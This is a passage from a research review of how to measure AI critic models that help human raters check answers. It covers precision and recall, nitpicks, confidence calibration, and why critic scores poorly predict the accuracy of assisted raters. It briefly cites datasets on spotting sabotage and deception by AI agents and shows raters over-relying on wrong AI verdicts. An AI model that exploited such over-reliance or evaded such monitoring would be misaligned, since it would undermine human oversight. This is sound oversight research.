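Each false claim wastes ten minutes, and the time a catch saves is counted after subtracting the time spent checking it. Choosing critic X over critic Y brings 15 more catches and 75 more false claims. The extra false claims waste 750 minutes, so the two critics are equally good when a catch saves 50 minutes. Critic Y is better when a catch saves half an hour, and critic X is better when it saves two hours.

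F1 cannot reflect this because it contains no costs. It prefers critic Y, by 56% to 48%. A common variant lets the user give recall more weight:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With β at 2, which favours recall, critic X scores higher, at 55% to 49%. The choice of β also affects how real tools rank. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 11 code reviewers, CodeRabbit came eighth with β at 0.5 and first with β at 2, while Greptile fell from second to seventh.

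Choosing β to reflect how much false alarms and missed errors matter does not fully solve the problem, because F-scores also depend on errors that neither critic found. Suppose the answers contain 300 errors instead of 100, and both critics make the same claims. Their net benefits are unchanged, but critic X now has the higher F1, 27% to 25%. The tester seldom knows the total number of natural errors, so the ranking can depend on a guess.

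No single F-score can therefore rank critics for every use. A report should give the number of true and false claims per answer, so that readers can apply their own weights. It can also give the break-even point, which here is where catching an error does five times as much good as a false claim does harm. Minutes are a convenient unit for code review, but in other work the main harm from a false claim may be that a rater rejects a good answer, and a missed error may matter mainly because it harms users.

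### Counting nitpicks

Nitpicks only take up the reader's time, even when they are true, but in the comparison so far every true claim counts as having some value. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a correct remark about style can do more harm than good, such as one that flags a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

Suppose that 30 of critic X's 60 true claims are nitpicks, but only 5 of critic Y's 45 are, and that each nitpick wastes two minutes. If a real catch saves 120 minutes, critic X's net benefit falls from 6,300 minutes to 2,640, and critic Y's from 5,250 to 4,640. Critic Y is now the better choice, and would be however much time a catch saved, because it finds more errors that matter and makes fewer false claims. A developer who counted nitpicks as full catches would have chosen critic X.

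Calling nitpicks false alarms is also a mistake. A false claim can lead a rater to reject a sound answer, while a nitpick mostly wastes time, and the two faults need different remedies. McAleese and colleagues had raters score the two separately, but their main comparison of people and models combines them, so readers cannot tell how much of the critics' higher rate comes from false claims and how much from nitpicks.

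The clearest approach is to count claims in three groups: true claims that matter, nitpicks and false claims. Evaluators can then report precision in two ways, as the share of claims that are true and as the share that are both true and important. These shares are 40% and 20% for critic X, and 75% and 67% for critic Y. Nitpicks should not count towards recall, and trivial flaws should not count among the errors a critic was supposed to find.

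It is harder to judge whether a criticism is trivial than whether it is correct. In the study of scientific reviews, experts rated correct criticisms on a three-level scale: significant, marginal, or so minor that the reviewer should have left them out. Two experts chose the same level 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% agreement on correctness. Whether maintainers fix a bug is also an uncertain guide to whether it matters. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. Some of those bugs may not matter, but maintainers may never have noticed others or had time to fix them.

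Testers should therefore define what counts as a nitpick before they see the critiques, based on the decision the rater has to make. Graders should then apply that definition without knowing which critic made the claim. A slightly awkward variable name is a nitpick if the rater has to decide whether a program works, but it may be a legitimate reason to prefer one of two working programs.

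## Does a critic's confidence show when it is wrong?

Raters can't check every comment a critic makes, and developers can't have people check every answer. With a good confidence score, a tool could list the critic's most reliable comments first or hide the least reliable ones. It could also send an answer to a person only when the critic's confidence in its verdict is low.

These uses require different things of the score. Sorting comments only requires that true ones tend to score higher than false ones. Hiding comments below a threshold that weighs the value of true comments against the time lost to false ones also requires calibration. If a comment is worth showing when it has at least a 25% chance of being true, a critic that gives 40% to comments that are true 15% of the time will waste the rater's time by showing comments that should be hidden. Sending uncertain answers to people helps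 only if they judge those answers better than the critic does.

### Where the scores come from

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the critic to rate its confidence as a number along with its verdict or comment. This needs only one run and works with almost any model.

Another way to measure a critic's confidence is to run it several times and count how often the runs agree. This is easy with verdicts because there are only a few possible ones. With comments, someone also has to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same error.

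Developers can also train a scorer on examples that people have labelled. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained their model to estimate the probability that a critique is valid and helpful. They used this "helpfulness score" to choose among several critiques of the same summary, and the model then revised the summary in response to the chosen one. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only when the score had picked the critique. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the score contained some information about which critiques were good. The meta-verifier that Shao and colleagues built for proofs is a more recent scorer of this kind.

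Shi and colleagues compared a trained scorer with agreement among five samples, using answers from the model Qwen3.5-9B. Within single datasets, AUROC averaged 0.73 for the trained scorer and 0.70 for agreement, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the two safety datasets, the trained scorer was clearly better, at 0.73 against 0.62, and it needed a fifth of the computation.

One of those datasets tests whether a model can spot sabotage by AI agents. Qwen gave the same answer all five times on 62% of its items, and agreement among the answers had an AUROC of only 0.56. Repeated sampling can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, but a trained scorer can if the mistake resembles ones that people have already labelled.

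### Fact-checking with fifty samples

Jain and colleagues measured the confidence of a fact-checking model, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, by the agreement among 50 samples. On average, about 33 samples per sentence passed a format check. The model's confidence was fairly well calibrated on 1,918 sentences from real chatbot answers. As its confidence fell, its accuracy fell more steeply than the accuracy of human majorities did.

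| Confidence of the AI | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right | Errors by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | about 111 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% | about 125 |

The second row and the numbers of errors follow from the published totals. Using the human verdict for the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. When raters with more practice later judged the sentences again, the same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy.

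The uncertain sentences made up 15% of the total and contained 47% of the AI's errors, so confidence is a useful guide to where people should look first. But the other 53% of errors were in sentences with confidence above the threshold, which nobody would have reviewed.

### Good calibration overall, poor calibration on each task

Shi and colleagues tested confidence on a wider range of tasks, including judging chatbot replies, solving puzzles and spotting deception. Claude Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, and Gemini's had an AUROC of 0.68. Both separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but the confidence scores for right and wrong answers still overlapped a lot.

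The researchers also rescaled the scores to improve their calibration. One method they used, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to examples with known answers:

$$\hat p=\sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p)+b\bigr)$$

Here logit converts the original confidence *p* into log odds, and σ converts the result back into a probability. If *a* is positive, rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. Rescaling can correct a model that is too confident in general, but it can't help a rater find the wrong answers.

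After rescaling, the calibration error was between 0.04 and 0.09 on all the datasets pooled together, but between 0.14 and 0.18 within single datasets. The pooled error is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence in every answer in two datasets of equal size, and is right on 85% of the answers in one and 55% in the other. It is right 70% of the time overall, so its pooled calibration error is zero, but its confidence is off by 15 points in each dataset. A rater usually works on one kind of task at a time, so the error within single datasets is the one that matters in practice.

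Some of the within-dataset error may be noise. Chance variation in a small bin counts as a calibration gap, and the smallest dataset had only about 60 test questions.

Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. If the model instead put 85% on every answer in the easier dataset and 55% on every answer in the harder one, it would be perfectly calibrated in both. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.68, even though its scores within each dataset would be identical and so couldn't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Testers should calculate calibration and discrimination separately for each kind of task.

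Shi and colleagues then used confidence to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, rescaling method and human-AI pairing. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

A model's uncertainty doesn't show that a person would do better. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, and people disagreed with Sonnet, people were right more often on questions about culture (33 against 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 against 11). Models can also be consistently wrong. On unsafe tasks for a household robot, a rule based on agreement among Sonnet's answers kept its wrong answer in 39 cases where the human raters were right, because all five answers were the same.

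### Errors made with high confidence

Confident errors are the hardest to catch with a confidence score, and many models make a lot of them. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on pairs of answers, one correct and the other subtly wrong. Most of the models were overconfident. These are some of the results for stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
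|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39% | 89% |

For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 86% and 95%. This would happen if most of the models stated about 90% confidence no matter how often they were right. If so, the more accurate models look better calibrated mainly because their accuracy is closer to 90%.

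Two other ways of measuring GPT-4o's confidence were even less well calibrated than its stated confidence. Calibration error was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.45 for the probabilities the model gave to each choice, and 0.47 for agreement among ten samples. Agreement worked well for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, so a method that suits one model and task may fail on another.

Not all of the newest models are overconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models named the author of a text and stated their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to state too little confidence, and they named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1%, and its average confidence was 43% although it was right only 5% of the time. Naming an author is a different task from finding errors,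 so these results don't show how well calibrated the models would be as critics.

Asking a second model to check confident verdicts may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two models, Jev and Decider, that give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no comments. The AUROC of their confidence was between 0.57 and 0.78 on six of seven sets of answers graded on a scale, and close to chance on the seventh.

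The researchers took each model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that would be expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending the uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single model.

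Some of these confident errors may not be errors. On the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that an answer key marked several correct answers as wrong. Fixing the key raised two models' measured accuracy by three and four points and made them look much better calibrated.

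Mistakes in an answer key distort results most where real errors are rare, as they are among a good critic's confident verdicts. Experts should therefore recheck the confident verdicts that were marked wrong before anyone concludes that a critic is overconfident.

### Confidence in a single comment

Jain et al. and Shi et al. measured confidence in an AI's verdicts, not in a critique's individual comments. A critic can be rightly confident that an answer is flawed and still give an invented reason, so good scores for verdicts don't show that a tool can safely sort or hide comments by confidence.

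Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, came closer to testing comments. A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. They made 48 pairs, each with one sound backtest and one that differed only by a planted flaw. Four models, most of them small, named any flaw they found, cited the lines that contained it and stated their confidence. Among the reviews with a confidence above 85%, the models still wrongly flagged 35.0% of the sound backtests. In many of these false alarms, the models cited lines meant to prevent the flaw they reported.

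Ulesov and colleagues also gave one model four roles. Its average confidence was about 95% in the two roles that led to zero and one false alarms, and 93% and 91% in the two that led to five and six. The researchers conclude that a confidence filter would remove the more reliable roles' comments first, but those roles had higher average confidence, which suggests the opposite. The four roles led to only 12 false alarms in total, so the averages are weak evidence for either conclusion.

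*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* looked at individual factual claims in biographies. Average confidence was 92% for claims the evidence supported and 83% for claims it contradicted, with an AUROC of 0.88. False claims usually had lower scores than true ones, but a reader who saw "83%" would hardly suspect an error. Only five claims were contradicted, so the AUROC is very uncertain.

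A scorer trained for one narrow job can do much better. *EviGen* (2026) presents a model that checks each step of clinical reasoning. The model separated correct steps from corrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.978, but its raw calibration error was 0.78. Platt scaling reduced that error to 0.028, though this figure may be too optimistic because the researchers fitted the scaling on their held-out test set. The corrupted steps may also have been easier to spot than natural errors.

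The difference between these AUROC values matters when a tool hides comments. Suppose a critic makes 80 true comments and 20 false ones, and the tool hides every comment that scores below a cutoff set to remove half of the false ones. If the scores of true and false comments follow bell curves of equal width, the tool also hides some true comments.

| AUROC | True comments hidden | Precision of the comments still shown |
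|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 of 80 | 80% |
| 0.68 | 20 of 80 | 86% |
| 0.73 | 15 of 80 | 87% |
| 0.88 | 4 of 80 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 0 of 80 | 89% |

Precision is similar in the last four rows, so a developer who looked only at precision would miss most of the difference between them. At 0.68, Gemini's figure for verdicts, removing ten false comments also removes twenty true ones. Showing low-scoring comments further down the list would be safer than hiding them.

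### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

A model may recognize a bad answer without being able to point out what is wrong with it. Its confidence in the answer would then contain information that its comments lack. Saunders and colleagues developed a way to measure this gap by comparing three abilities on the same scale.

- **Generation (G):** the model writes one answer, and the tester measures its quality.
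- **Discrimination (D):** the model writes two answers, and the tester keeps the one that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. People judge how severe the flaws in the critiques are, counting invalid critiques as harmless, and the tester keeps the answer with the less severe critique.

The gaps are the differences in quality between the answers chosen in these ways. For example, if a model's answers are right 60% of the time, two independent answers will include exactly one right answer in 48% of cases. The tester's choice affects accuracy only in those cases. If choosing by discrimination gives the right answer in five sixths of them and choosing by critiques gives it in two thirds, the results are as follows.

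| How the tester chooses | Answers that are right |
|---|---|
| One answer, no choice (G) | 60% |
| By critiques (C) | 68% |
| By the model's own rating (D) | 76% |
| Perfect choice | 84% |

The gap between critique and discrimination is 8 points here. A positive gap suggests that the model notices flaws it doesn't explain in a way people accept. Because the model chooses between two answers to the same question, it can't score well just by recognising which questions are hard, as it can with pooled AUROC.

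In the 2022 results, selecting answers by either discrimination or critiques usually worked better than chance. Discrimination did better than critiques on summaries and a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading questions. The gap on summaries stayed about the same as models got larger, so there was no sign that larger models were getting better at explaining the flaws they noticed. The gap may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks.

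A gap in either direction can also have other causes. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model may recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor, which would improve its ratings without detecting a specific flaw. Critiques have a different advantage because people check them. A model can suggest a flaw it has little confidence in, and the tester will ignore the suggestion if it is wrong.

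McAleese and colleagues returned to this question in 2024 with the classifiers they had trained to detect tampered code. To make the classifiers as accurate as possible, they added a lot of other good and bad code to the training data. If a classifier captured everything the model had learned, critics should rarely have found bugs in code that the classifier confidently predicted had none. But critics caught about half of the bugs that the largest classifier had most confidently missed. The classifiers' scores were also not especially good predictors of how well critics would do. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to extract what the model had learned, and they left measuring the gap to later work.

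This comparison shows that critics and classifiers missed different bugs. A developer who skipped the critique whenever a classifier was confident that the code was sound would have missed bugs that a critic could have pointed out to a rater. The comparison doesn't show that critics were better overall, because it covers only the classifier's worst cases. The critics' worst cases might have included bugs that only the classifier detected.

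## Do critic scores predict how accurate assisted raters become?

A critic's scores when tested alone don't reliably predict how accurate assisted raters will be, because raters respond differently to different critics. Developers would like to use the scores this way because testing a critic alone is much cheaper than running experiments with people.

As described earlier, assisted accuracy depends on how often the critic's verdict is right (*a*), how accurate raters are when it is right (*q*<sub>1</sub>), and how accurate they are when it is wrong (*q*<sub>0</sub>).

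$$\text{assisted accuracy}=a\,q_1+(1-a)\,q_0$$

Only *a* describes the critic alone. The other two numbers also depend on the raters, and they can reverse the order of two critics.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's verdict is right | 90% | 80% |
| Raters are right where the critic is right | 92% | 92% |
| Raters are right where the critic is wrong | 20% | 65% |
| Assisted accuracy | 84.8% | 86.6% |

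Critic A is ten points more accurate than critic B, but critic B's raters are more accurate than critic A's because they resist more of their critic's mistakes. The two groups of raters would be equally accurate if critic A's raters were right on 38% of its mistakes instead of 20%. A developer willing to use a critic without raters should still choose critic A, because its own verdicts are more accurate than those of either group of raters.

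If *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> stay fixed, each extra point of critic accuracy raises assisted accuracy by *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub> points. The increase is 0.72 points for critic A's raters and 0.27 for critic B's. If raters copy every verdict, their assisted accuracy equals the critic's accuracy, so the critic's score predicts it perfectly. The prediction gets worse as raters use more of their own judgement.

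The two rates may also change as critics improve, because the mistakes that remain may be harder for people too. When Jain and colleagues had people check sentences without AI help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, but on only 61.5% of those it got wrong. Low accuracy where a critic is wrong therefore does not prove that the critic misled anyone.

### Good at planted bugs, little help with competition code

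The critics built by McAleese and colleagues beat experienced contractors at catching planted bugs, but critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the passing program from two competition solutions.

The critic in this test was an early model of GPT-4's size that wrote one critique per solution, without the search that the finished CriticGPT used. The researchers attribute the result to the critic's small share of computation, but they did not test whether more would have helped. Contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, which left plenty of room for a better critic to improve it.

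A simple model shows how a critic can have some ability to find bugs and still not help a rater choose between a passing program and a failing one. Suppose the critic flags the failing program with probability *r* and the passing one with probability *f*, independently. If it flags only one of them, the rater picks the other. Otherwise the rater decides alone and is right with probability *h*.

$$\text{accuracy}=r(1-f)+\bigl[rf+(1-r)(1-f)\bigr]h$$

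If raters are right 60% of the time alone, a critic with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% raises their accuracy to 88%. On harder programs, the critic's recall might fall to 30% and its false alarm rate rise to 25%. It still flags failing programs more often than passing ones, but it lowers the raters' accuracy to 58.5%. When it flags only one program, that program is the failing one 56% of the time, so raters who are right 60% of the time alone would do better to trust their own judgment.

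The real critic missed most of the bugs in the competition code, so the result mainly shows that recall on planted bugs in everyday code poorly predicted how much critics would help with competition code. A useful prediction has to start from the critic's recall and false alarm rate on the kind of answers raters will judge.

### One fact-checker, nine displays

Jain and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a critic's accuracy is not enough to predict how accurate assisted raters become, because they kept the AI the same and changed only what raters saw. Their fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Eight groups of raters saw different parts of this output. A ninth saw a "debate", made up of one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate,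 and a tenth had no help.

The main comparison covers the 280 low-confidence sentences mentioned earlier, on which 60.5% of the AI's verdicts were right.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures. Across all nine displays, raters' average accuracy ranged from 64.9% with the debate to 73.3% with the evidence. The AI's accuracy was the same throughout, so it cannot explain any of this difference.

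Search results with selected evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more where the AI was right, but it also caused over-reliance, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Search results without selected evidence made almost no difference. The debate also made almost no difference, perhaps because it contained so much text that raters ignored it.

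The evidence may have done no harm because it can be accurate even when the verdict is wrong. An earlier study, Si and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), had similar results. According to Jain and colleagues, it found that showing people retrieved passages avoided over-reliance on the AI, while explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance but made people less willing to follow the AI when it was right.

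Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with a confidence score still did significantly worse than unassisted raters. This happened even though the scores were fairly well calibrated, none was above 62% on these sentences, and the assistant came with warnings that its information could be misleading.

Carelessness does not fully explain why raters over-relied on the AI. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, unassisted raters were 67.1% accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, up from 61.4% without it. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI.

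Which display is best depends on how accurate the AI is. If the conditional accuracies in the table stayed the same, the display with the reasoning and verdict would beat the evidence display once the AI was right on more than about 74% of sentences. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat the evidence display at higher confidence levels, where the AI was more accurate. A display chosen because it tested well on easy answers could therefore be the wrong choice for hard ones.

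### The same assistant with more experienced raters

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unassisted accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The evidence display no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. They did not retest showing the verdict and confidence on their own.

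The assistant had not changed, so any score for it would have stayed the same even though its effect on raters went from neutral to harmful. This was probably because raters had less to gain from it. They were now much more accurate than the AI, which was at 60.5%, and following it more often meant giving up correct judgements.

Practice may also explain much of the two-point gain in one of the study's main results. The study combined the AI's verdicts where it was confident with raters' majority votes elsewhere. This gave 89.3% accuracy when the raters had no help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence. But the researchers had collected the unassisted ratings earlier, and the assisted group included people who had taken part before. When they later collected both kinds of ratings in the same round, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence.

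### Small overall changes with large changes underneath

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. In one, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high. Neither kind of help was a critique, and the comparison is observational.

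These are the results for majority votes of three raters. The figures for questions the AI got right follow from the published totals.

| | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet: no help | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| Compared with Gemini: no help | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

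Overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, but assisted raters were right on far fewer of the questions that the AI got wrong. Both kinds of help made the raters' answers more like the AI's. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one on a test of deception, and 16% did on a test about which chatbot reply a user preferred. On the dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of its subtasks, which left little for people to work out.

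Overall accuracy can also hide a change in which mistakes raters make. In one dataset, people decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan. On detailed, unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. If approving an unsafe plan is the worse mistake, the drop on unsafe plans matters more than the average.

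### Does it help if the AI is better than the rater?

Raters can gain more from an AI that is more accurate than they are unassisted, so the AI's lead over them may predict the effect of assistance better than its accuracy does. The table gives a rough check, using Shi and colleagues' results by dataset on the 3,163 questions they set aside for testing. The AI's lead is its accuracy minus that of unassisted raters, and the change is assisted accuracy minus unassisted accuracy, both in percentage points.

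| Task | Sonnet's lead | Change with its suggestions | Gemini's lead | Change with its subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | +47 | +31 | +34 | +34 |
| Reasoning puzzles | +9 | +2 | +7 | +8 |
| Sabotage by AI agents | +8 | +5 | +11 | +11 |
| Preferred chatbot reply | +7 | +4 | +3 | −1 |
| Cultural knowledge | +2 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| Facts that need a web search | +1 | −27 | +9 | −4 |
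| Deception | 0 | −5 | −4 | +1 |
| Unsafe robot plans | −6 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

When the AI scored at least seven points higher than unassisted raters, raters were usually more accurate with assistance. When the AI had little or no lead, their accuracy usually changed little or fell. Two things weaken this evidence. The largest effect comes from a dataset with only 58 test questions. Also, the AI's lead and the change in accuracy are both calculated by subtracting the same unassisted score, so if unassisted raters happened to do badly, both figures would rise by chance.

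The clearest exception is questions that need a web search. Sonnet scored 81% on these, about the same as unassisted raters, but raters who saw its suggestions scored 53%. This is probably because the models could search the web when the researchers scored them, while the assistants that raters used could not. A model's score predicts little about assisted raters' accuracy if their assistant lacks a capability the model had when it was tested.

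Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges also fit the idea that it matters how much more accurate the critic is than the judge. Adding a critic made no difference when its verdicts were about as accurate as the judge's own.

The more accurate the AI is relative to the rater, the more it can raise the rater's accuracy, but the harder it is for the two together to beat the AI alone. This reconciles the table with *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Jain and colleagues cite it as showing that human-AI teams often do worse than one of their members alone, and that people find it harder to improve on the AI's work when the AI is better than they are. For example, an AI that is right 95% of the time could raise raters' accuracy from 60% to 85%, which is a large gain but still worse than using the AI alone.

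The lead also doesn't show whether a particular form of help suits the task. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to split questions into subtasks for people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but made no difference on three tests of deception. The researchers suggest the subtasks directed people to judge what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI was behaving deceptively. The results come from small subsets of questions on which the model had low confidence, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

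### Better individuals, hardly better majorities

Developers often collect several ratings of the same answer and use the majority view. This works best when raters make different mistakes. A critic that leads them all to the same mistake reduces that benefit, so a measurement that predicts the accuracy of one assisted rater may not predict the accuracy of a group.

Shi and colleagues' figures for cultural knowledge show how large the difference can be.

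| Help | Individual raters | Majority of three | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 71.0% | 10.8 points |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 66.9% | 71.6% | 4.7 points |
| Gemini's subtasks | 68.9% | 72.8% | 3.9 points |

With help, the average rater was seven to nine points more accurate, but the majority vote improved by no more than two points. Voting had already corrected many of the individual mistakes that the AI helped with. A developer who uses majority votes would have greatly overestimated the benefit by testing individual raters.

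The effect didn't appear on the reasoning puzzles, where voting added about as much with help as without it. The effect probably depends on how strongly the assistance steers raters towards the same wrong answer.

### When reviewers find only what the critic found

Most experiments so far used general assistants. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested real critiques with 29 people, almost all of them professional developers. The researchers planted 48 issues, ranging from logic bugs to duplicated code and misleading documentation, in twelve programs. Participants reviewed some programs alone and others starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4). In a third condition, they started from a review that the researchers had written to identify every planted issue and nothing else, but were told that it was automated. Participants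 completed 24 reviews in each condition.

| Starting point | Planted issues in the supplied review | Planted issues in the final review (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No supplied review | none | 50% |
| ChatGPT's review | 42% on average | 50% |
| Complete review | 100% | 100% |

ChatGPT's reviews contained a substantial share of the planted issues, but the participants who received them found no more than those who worked alone. A relation like the one for verdicts helps to explain why. If the critic's recall is *r*, raters keep a share *k* of its true comments, and they find a share *s* of the errors it missed, then

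$$\text{assisted recall}=r\,k+(1-r)\,s$$

Participants kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments on average. If they kept the same share of its comments on planted issues and still found half of the issues it missed, their final reviews should have contained about 66% of the planted issues. The reviews contained 50%, which would mean participants found only about 22% of what ChatGPT missed. These figures are rough because they combine averages with medians. The issues ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find.

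Judging by their comments, participants who started from ChatGPT's reviews also searched less widely. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied reviews drew attention to the places they mentioned and away from the rest of the program. A critic's recall then overstates its benefit, because raters who use the critic miss some problems they would have found themselves.

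The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. After adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the reviewer's experience, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT's reviews had almost exactly zero effect. But the 95% interval runs from halving to doubling the odds of finding an issue. For someone who finds 50% of issues alone, that is a range of about 33% to 66%, so the optimistic prediction of 66% is just about compatible with the data. The critic is also old, and a current one would probably catch many more of the issues.

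With the complete reviews, the critic's recall predicted the raters' recall almost perfectly, because the raters kept nearly every comment. These reviews contained no false claims or nitpicks, so the result shows that raters accept true comments but not whether they would have rejected false ones.

Counting comments would have made ChatGPT's reviews look much better. Final reports written with their help contained 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 from people working alone. But many of the additional issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues and 1.6 for the other issues ChatGPT raised. ChatGPT's reviews did not save time either.

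### Noticing an error without changing the rating

People can also recognise that an AI is wrong but barely adjust their own ratings in response. In *EduPanel*, the 2026 study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts agreed less with assessments that contained a planted error than with correct ones (average agreement scores of 2.73 and 3.85). When they could then revise their own ratings of the videos, they changed 21% of them where the AI's assessment contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

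The experts' agreement scores therefore did little to predict whether the AI would change their ratings. Experts who keep their original ratings are hard to mislead, but they gain little from an AI that is right.

Results like these are a problem for tests in which people judge only the critic's comments. Such a test may show that raters can tell good comments from bad ones, but it can't predict assisted accuracy unless it also records what they decide about the answer itself.

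### Which measurements come closest

None of these experiments compared enough critics to calculate how strongly each score correlates with assisted accuracy. They do suggest which measurements are more useful, and the two relations above explain why.

The most informative measurement of the critic alone is probably its recall on errors that unassisted raters miss, in the kind of answers the raters will judge. Suppose raters working alone catch 50 of 100 errors. Critic C catches 60 of the 100, but only 15 that the raters missed, while critic D catches 45, including 35 that the raters missed.

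| | Critic C | Critic D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by the critic | 60 | 45 |
| Errors caught by the critic that raters had missed | 15 | 35 |
| Errors caught by assisted raters | 62 | 78 |

The last row assumes that raters accept 80% of true comments and still find everything they would have found alone. Critic C has higher recall, but critic D is far more useful. To measure this, the tester needs one round of unassisted ratings, which they can reuse for every new critic.

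Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared people with a second AI. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model. Their average accuracy did not reflect what they added, because that depended on which items they got right.

This measurement is probably still too optimistic, because raters may search less once they have a critic's comments, as Tufano and colleagues' participants seem to have done. It also leaves out the harm from false claims, which depends on how many of those claims raters believe.

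Measuring how convincing a false claim is requires human raters, but a fairly small test can give a useful estimate. If a critic's accuracy is already known, the main uncertainty in predicting assisted accuracy is often how accurate raters are when the critic is wrong. About 100 independent judgements of answers the critic got wrong can estimate this to within 10 points. For a critic that is right 90% of the time, a 10-point error in this estimate changes predicted assisted accuracy by only one point. With randomly chosen answers, the tester would need about 1,000 judgements to get 100 where this critic was wrong.

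The test has to include plenty of answers on which the critic is right. Otherwise raters will soon notice that it is often wrong and trust it less than they would in ordinary use. The estimate also applies only to raters similar to those tested, since practice alone changed the effect of Jain and colleagues' assistant.
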